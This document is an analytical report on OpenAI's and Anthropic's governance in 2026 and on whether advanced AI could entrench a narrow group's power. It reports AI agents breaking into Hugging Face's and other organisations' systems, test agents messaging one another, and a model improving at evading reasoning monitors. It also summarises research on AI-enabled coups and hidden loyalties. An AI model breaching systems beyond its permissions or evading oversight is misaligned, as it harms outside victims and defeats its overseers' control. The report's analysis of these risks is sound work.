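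The Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in share rights at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It received the stake only in late October, so the 2025 grants are not a fair measure of its giving. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026) reports that by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved grants equal about 0.6 per cent of the stake's value at the end of 2025.

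### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026 the same coalition, Not For Private Gain (2026), published a review of 20 OpenAI commitments. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight because it found no contrary evidence. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough staff, and having a majority of independent directors. It rated one commitment partially compliant and one uncertain, and found it too early to judge the last two. The reviewers work for Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two advocacy groups that have publicly opposed OpenAI, so their failure to find a clear breach counts in the company's favour. But the eight presumptions also show that the public has little information with which to check compliance.

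The safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. He did not say which models or why. The two delays are more than Facebook's users achieved in three votes, but they do not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release that OpenAI's income depended on.

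Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time. The Foundation also had no chief executive. When Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. His answer is accurate about who does the research, but it is an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

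The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website that assessed the company a year after the restructuring, calls this a last-minute move, although it came more than six weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already there in 2025, but Delaware's summary simply calls for two such directors. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version, and he is far better qualified than most directors to question OpenAI's engineers. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

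The critics say OpenAI met the minimum governance requirements "but not the intent". They list business ties that could affect directors' judgement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine his dealings. Owning a stake does not prove that a director acted on it, but a board with so many outside interests is poorly placed to certify its own independence.

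*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, but the legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged under the agreement with California. The critics' count of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years is better supported.

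### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, a team noticed that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test involved but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests.

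The agreements with the attorneys general cover such decisions, since the safety committee is supposed to oversee how models are developed as well as their release. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which would not have helped here because the harm came from a model still in testing. Kolter is entitled to any safety information the company's board receives, but this helps him only if managers tell the board. The state commissions that regulated Bell had a similar weakness, because they set telephone rates using Bell's own accounts.

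OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's new rules. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal use of models that can operate other software, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These are substantial changes, and some slow the company down. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be" reviewed internally and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which ones must go to a director.

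California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents. These officials can go to court to get the information they want, while the safety committee has to rely on what OpenAI's managers give it.

### The missing rules for critical models

OpenAI wrote its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The framework rates dangerous abilities as "high" or "critical". The April 2025 version specified no safeguards for models with critical abilities, and OpenAI said it would update the document before any model reached that level.

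On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the point where, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain noted that the framework still contained no safeguards for such a model, and that OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

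OpenAI had promised on 18 August to revise the framework. Meanwhile it paused some of its work on Astra, tested the model in isolation and restricted the model's access to networks. These measures may well have been adequate, and having safeguards matters more than which document they appear in. But the purpose of writing the rules first was to settle what "safe enough" meant before OpenAI had an expensive finished model that it wanted to sell. By September the company was setting the standard while applying it to its own product.

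OpenAI has continued to use the framework's ratings. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which the company released in November. OpenAI gave both a critical rating for cybersecurity and gave GPT-6.2 Astra a high rating for "AI self-improvement". Astra was the first model with a high rating in that category that OpenAI had made available outside the company. OpenAI described the safeguards for these models as its strongest yet.

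OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking these rules can lead to penalties in California. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and it mostly applies to models that OpenAI has released. Regulators therefore find the stricter promise in the older framework harder to enforce.

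### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's critics

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and to award $150 billion to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors rejected his claims on 18 May 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did so because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

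Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Musk also runs a competing AI company, which gave OpenAI grounds to question his motives. The decision left the attorneys general as the main enforcers of the nonprofit's duties.

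In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofit organisations, several of which had opposed its restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later co-wrote the coalition's 2026 review, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home for his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for such campaigns. Encode said that Musk was not paying for its campaign. It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about links to Musk, but messages about the bill were much less relevant to the lawsuit. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

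Brockman has also become a major political donor. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. OpenAI has said that it does not fund such committees and that its executives give as individuals. This distinction matters in law, but less to a state legislator, who still has to expect a well-funded opponent with ties to the company's president.

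OpenAI's critics have kept publishing, and the attorneys general adopted some of their proposals. OpenAI's treatment of them does not resemble the Cheka's repression or the removal of Oppenheimer's clearance, but the subpoenas and exit agreements made criticism riskier for people with far less money than the company.

### Promises and results

| Promise | Date | What OpenAI delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
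| Research free of any need for profit | 2015 | A pure nonprofit until 2019, with outside investors since | Not For Private Gain |
| Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | 2018 | Still in the published Charter; no public plan for carrying it out | Not For Private Gain |
| Profits above a cap for the nonprofit | 2019 | Abolished in 2025 in exchange for a 26% stake and a warrant | Not For Private Gain |
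| 20% of computing power for alignment | 2023 | Reportedly never close to that share; team disbanded in 2024 | *Fortune* |
| Safeguards for critical models before one exists | April 2025 | First critical model in September 2026, before the update | Not For Private Gain |
| A committee that can halt releases | October 2025 | Two formal requests for delay | Not For Private Gain |
| A second director on the nonprofit's board only | October 2025 | Paul Christiano, September 2026 | *OpenAI Report Card* |

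OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general better than those it made voluntarily. The promises to the attorneys general are also newer and more precise, which makes them easier to keep and to check. But the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over them, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could enforce them. The profit cap and the computing pledge are better evidence, and OpenAI changed both when they became expensive.

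### Money, and the essay on human control

OpenAI depends on outsiders more than any other group in these cases except perhaps the early Bolsheviks. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. OpenAI hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027. The Foundation would keep control only if its special shares survived that sale.

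Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion a year in late September, but the later report gives about $50 billion a year at the end of both September and November. A quarter with $10 billion of revenue equals $40 billion a year. Sales were rising quickly, so the annual rate would have been higher by the end of the quarter. That makes $50 billion plausible and $70 billion probably too high, unless Axios's sources were counting something else.

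On 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that AI developers limit how far their systems' intelligence can exceed people's, and prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they declared they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

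OpenAI suggests using perplexity and other tests to mark the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. OpenAI will publish its own scores, from which competitors could learn something about its progress. According to The Free Press Journal, the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards, and that pausing work on its best models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A common standard would reduce that disadvantage.

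The essay is about people keeping control of AI, not the public keeping control of OpenAI. Altman had mentioned both issues in September, when he warned that power might concentrate in a single person or company. In The Free Press Journal's summary, neither of the essay's two principles names anyone who could overrule a developer. The principles depend on the companies' willingness to follow them, as does the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed in September.

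OpenAI's existing obligations are less ambitious but firmer. Its directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, whatever its competitors do, and the Foundation's committee can stop a release without waiting for an industry standard. The Charter goes further than the essay by committing OpenAI to give way to a rival. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, the company should by now be able to say which rivals would qualify for its help. The agreement with California obliges OpenAI only to publish the Charter as a statement of its principles, and the commitment to give way is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

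OpenAI proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor a model reliably, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had released the model that same month.

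## Anthropic's founders and its trust since 2021

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only company in these cases whose leaders announced in advance that they meant to keep control within a small group. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues, all formerly of OpenAI, founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Their mandate came from investors, employees and customers, without a vote by anyone outside the company, and depended partly on a reputation for caution.

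Like OpenAI's business today, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors. The trustees began by filling one of five board seats and now fill four of seven.

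### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, sets out who can vote on what.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
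| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has only one Class F share and one Class T share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. The members are the two Amodeis, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish.

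The founders also own Class A shares, which together make up about 10 per cent of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that this stake, split seven ways, would have given them little say once the public could buy shares. Mark Zuckerberg solved the same problem at Facebook with supervoting shares, but he must keep about a tenth of the company to outvote everyone else, while Anthropic's founders can keep far less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder keeps a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98 per cent of their shares. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent, which would leave them with roughly 2 per cent of the company and 50.1 per cent of the vote.

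### A proposal that the founders oppose

Suppose every public shareholder supports a proposal that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, and all seven founders oppose it. Out of every 1,000 votes, the founders cast 501 against through their Class F shares. If they also own 15 per cent of the Class A shares, they cast another 75 against. Public shareholders cast the rest in favour, and the proposal fails by 576 votes to 424.

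Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If four opposed a proposal, all 501 Class F votes would go against it, and it would fail even if the other three founders voted their own Class A shares in favour and every other shareholder supported it.

Lichtenberg explains, however, that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. So if one founder had left and the other six split evenly, public shareholders could decide the matter.

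Public shareholders cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. The trustees fill four seats, and the founders have enough votes to fill the other three. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but it exempts companies like Anthropic in which one holder elects most of the board.

### When founders leave

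Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave first, so the arrangement could last for decades. Control could also pass to fewer people as founders leave. If Founder LLC keeps deciding by majority, three votes will be enough when five members remain. When three remain, two people could control half the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

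Shareholders would not gain control of the company if Class F ended. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees would still choose most of the board. The directors would also then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Many companies once used staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers.

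### Who can change the trust

The trustees' power is less secure than the founders', because shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from 2024, quotes the lawyers who designed the trust as saying that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority was needed, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors might reach it.

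The 2026 share structure makes the founders central to any such vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's earlier *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, which fits that reading. Outside investors have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote and could not form a supermajority without the founders. Whatever the exact percentage, the founders would mainly have to persuade their own employees.

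### If the founders and the trust disagree

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was releasing models too quickly, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But the board could, and the trustees choose most of its members. If their four directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them. The founders' 50.1 per cent would not help Amodei at this stage, because Class F does not vote on the trust's seats.

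Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve mergers and changes to the company's charter, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block the other.

If a founder were dismissed, the founders' best response would be to change the trust with the employees' help. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 just by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and, if Mowshowitz is right, could also help vote to remove the trust's powers. The trustees would therefore need to convince a large part of the staff before they acted against a founder. OpenAI's directors did not try this, and the trustees might find it hard because they do not work at the company.

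After the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, thought it could (TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Israel's view was reasonable while the trustees filled only one board seat, but Hadfield's looks more plausible now that they can replace a majority of the board.

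### The case for insulation, and two kinds of critic

Anthropic's founders believe that AI may soon become immensely powerful and that the companies building it still face few restraints. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, gives this belief as the trust's starting point. Investors who wanted quick returns might push a company to release a dangerous model, or sell the company to a buyer who would. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus and warns investors that its decisions may cost them money.

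This is a good argument against giving impatient investors control, but shareholders sometimes want a company to be more careful. The Straits Times recalls that activists at Meta's annual meetings raised concerns about children's safety for years. Meta resisted them, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle related complaints. Shareholders with similar worries about Claude would have no more power than Meta's did.

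People outside the company have even less control over it. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors ignore the public purpose, but it gives users no such right. Customers can switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, which puts pressure on Anthropic's prices and service, but this doesn't protect people who have never used Claude and would be harmed by an accident or attack that Claude made possible.

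In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and shared it first with 12 large companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) approve of the warning but object that Anthropic invited no labour union or civil society group. The companies were the right people to fix software, as Scorah and Petras partly accept, but Anthropic also decided alone who would get an early defence.

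Other critics worry more that the trust is too weak. The 2024 post pointed to shareholders' power to amend it, and *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the trust and the board opaque and open to investors' influence. A business ethics professor, in *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, considers the trust the best remaining check on any AI company's founders but fears that founder control may in effect overtake it. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October the trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have plenty of experience of government and large institutions, but none built a career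 in AI safety.

The trustees may be unable to stop the founders and also answer to nobody outside the company. Giving them enough power to stop the founders would make that lack of outside accountability more serious.

### The pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models that could pose greater dangers. The company originally promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new version, Anthropic might still delay development if it had a significant lead, but not if a competitor was close behind.

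Kaplan, one of the founders, said in an interview that month that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. His argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops, the others may reach the same abilities a few months later with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a pledge to pause could only matter when pausing would set the company back. OpenAI also abandoned its profit cap, but it had to negotiate the replacement with two attorneys general, whereas Anthropic could change its pledge by itself.

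The trust is not known to have objected, although the policy called for consulting it about changes. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan or won concessions in private. Either way, the trust did not preserve the company's most important voluntary limit on itself.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, includes criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who groups the rewrite with other conduct that he thinks contradicts Anthropic's stated aims. He notes that the company wrote a second, weaker set of rules to comply with new laws, and that these rules place no binding requirements on models it uses only internally. He also criticises a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biological questions, refusing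 to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a gift of about 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

The gift was worth about $70 billion at the price investors paid in November. The shares were Class N, which have no general votes, so the founders gave away much of the company's value without giving up any control. Most of Amodei's examples likewise involve giving up money but not control. They show that Anthropic will sacrifice income for its idea of the public good, while Calvin's main complaints are about who gets to enforce that idea.

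The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made the charge more bluntly on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its statement, "MisAnthropic", said Anthropic was not a safe AI company and accused it of gathering power in the name of the greater good. The group also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories, along with Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI. Though the signatories share a distrust of Anthropic, some want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster.

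### Coxon's resignation and the outside evaluators

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote online that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human lives in a race to build AI that improves itself. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary, reports that his posts drew more than 123 million views within a day, and that he answered "No, not yet" when *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners.

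Coxon warned about what competition would do to a company like Anthropic, but he did not reveal any hidden misconduct. Amuse on X argues that advocacy groups spread his warning, several of them funded through Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first large investment round. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Tallinn's funding does not affect whether Coxon's forecast is right.

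Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly endorsed the warning that evening and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He kept his job, whereas Arthur Tamplin's laboratory took away most of his staff when he criticised the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation limits. *What could be more topical on the EAF* does say, however, that Anthropic once hid non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and gave them up only after people criticised OpenAI for similar terms. By 2026, employees could evidently disagree in public, but they still had no way to make the founders change course short of leaving in large numbers.

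Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI companies to slow down together. He also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators who have employee-like access", who would check its safety practices and report incidents (Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*). Mowshowitz found that in the prospectus, as in the essay, Anthropic will admit the evaluators whatever other companies do but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

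The first results were modest. That month Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, eight weeks to investigate four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) says that Anthropic left room to extend the work. Investigating past incidents is still a much smaller commitment than having permanent evaluators with an employee's access. By late October METR had also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. It questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

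The Blaze doubts METR's independence because several of its people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known figures, who now works at Anthropic. Protos also reports a claim, which it did not verify, that METR depends indirectly on money from an Anthropic shareholder. METR says it refuses payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free for testing. The social ties are real and would matter if METR were the only check. But even a fully independent evaluator could only report its findings, and the board or the founders would still decide how to respond.

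### The dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that barred the armed forces from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon named it a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*), a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work.

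Anthropic sued, and according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling may not end the dispute, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had acted under two different supply-chain laws (askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*).

This was a much harder test than anything the trust has faced, and Anthropic kept its restrictions. It could afford to because its revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times that of a year earlier, mostly from businesses that did not need the Pentagon's approval to buy Claude. The founders' special votes did not yet exist, so they cannot explain the outcome. Independent courts and other customers protected the company in a way they could not have protected a Russian newspaper in 1918.

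One could also take a less favourable view of Anthropic's role in the dispute. An elected government tried to overrule a small group of executives about the military use of a powerful technology, and the executives prevailed. Many people will be glad they did, given what the government wanted. But Congress never voted on whether the armed forces may use AI for these purposes. Without a law, Anthropic's leaders could have changed their minds and removed the restrictions, just as they removed the pause pledge.

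### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. They opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls it the largest initial public offering in history. Buyers paid about $81 billion in the offering, including some $2 billion for shares the founders sold. Business partners invested another $26 billion privately. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including those it has promised to employees and others.

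The founders raised this money while keeping a majority on every general vote. Investors knew the terms and still paid more than the company had first asked. They may have trusted the founders, or they may have expected high profits and cared little about votes.

Anthropic still depends heavily on other people's cooperation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is almost seven times the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. It also made an operating loss in the third quarter. Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Their Class N shares carry no general votes, but supplying scarce computing power gives them influence over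 the company anyway.

Ordinary shareholders can put pressure on a company's leaders only by selling their shares. A collapse in Meta's share price in 2022 helped push Zuckerberg to cut costs, and Anthropic may need investors again before it has paid for its computers. That pressure will be weaker if index funds own many of Anthropic's shares, because they do not sell in protest. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

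## Whether advanced AI would make a narrow group's control last longer

OpenAI's directors lost to Sam Altman in 2023 because the staff would not work without him, and the Moscow coup of August 1991 failed when soldiers and security officers did not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this kind of limit on power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines did all this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to bargain with anyone. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink to almost nobody.

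A LessWrong post, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, makes the same point in economic terms. Almost everyone has some labour to withhold, but AI would let capital replace labour, and a few people own much of the world's capital.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to beat the best human experts at planning, persuasion and hacking, and about robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They think an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of such systems by 2030. These dates and numbers could be badly wrong without affecting the argument, which assumes only that machines will be good enough to do the jobs a ruler depends on.

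### Seizing power and keeping it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. They focus mainly on how someone might seize power, but the factors differ in how much they would help someone keep it.

AI systems that are openly loyal to a ruler matter most for keeping power. A head of state who commands the army by law could ask for military systems that obey him personally, and a legislature might agree during a crisis. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him. Iran's clergy could not replace the Revolutionary Guards, who protected them and then took over much of their power.

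Hidden loyalties in AI systems are mainly a way of seizing power, since someone who already rules openly has little need to hide whom his systems obey. They might also help a leader keep power after being removed. If a board dismissed a chief executive whose company's AI systems secretly followed him, the board would have only formal control of the company. Forethought thinks such loyalties are very hard to set up today without colleagues noticing, but expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI development.

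How much exclusive access to advanced AI helps a group keep power depends on how long the group stays well ahead of its rivals. A leading developer might extend its lead by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Bell's managers similarly kept their monopoly by buying other telephone companies and relying on state commissions to keep new ones out.

The historical premise of the argument is strong, but the prediction that powerful institutions would adopt machines loyal to one person is much less certain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. Armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. Even so, a system that follows the law needs a way to determine what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim to be acting legally, and someone will have decided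 beforehand which claim the system accepts.

### A toy model of essential groups

A toy model with invented numbers shows why it matters how many groups a ruler depends on. Suppose he depends on ten, such as the army, the police, tax officials and power engineers. Any one of them can end his control by refusing to cooperate, and each has a 3 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay loyal is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, so he has about a 26 per cent chance of losing control each year. If AI replaces eight of the groups, the chance that the other two stay loyal is 0.97², or about 94 per cent, and the yearly risk falls to about 6 per cent.

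| Essential groups | Chance of losing control in a year | Still in control after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5% | about 0.01% |
| 2 | 6% | 54% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 74% | 40% |

The model's most serious omission is that defections are linked. Soldiers watch whether other soldiers obey, and OpenAI's employees may have watched one another in a similar way in 2023. If all ten groups always acted together, the yearly risk would be 3 per cent, the same as for two groups that always acted together, so replacing eight of them would gain the ruler nothing. Real groups are neither completely independent nor completely united, so the model's estimate of the ruler's gain is probably too high.

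A single group can also rarely end a ruler's control alone. If two groups have to defect in the same year, the yearly risk is about 3.5 per cent with ten groups and 0.1 per cent with two. Replacing eight groups then cuts the risk by a factor of almost forty, compared with about four when one defection is enough. How much automation helps a ruler therefore depends heavily on how defections spread and how many the ruler can survive, and nobody can measure either in advance.

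The model also fixes each group's risk at 3 per cent, though the risk may depend on how many groups the ruler needs. A ruler with only two essential groups can pay each of them more, but they will also know how badly he needs them. And the model leaves out foreign armies, the ruler's death and the possibility that the machines will disobey.

### The estimates of November 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that the AI obeys its controllers.

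Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus explains that a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

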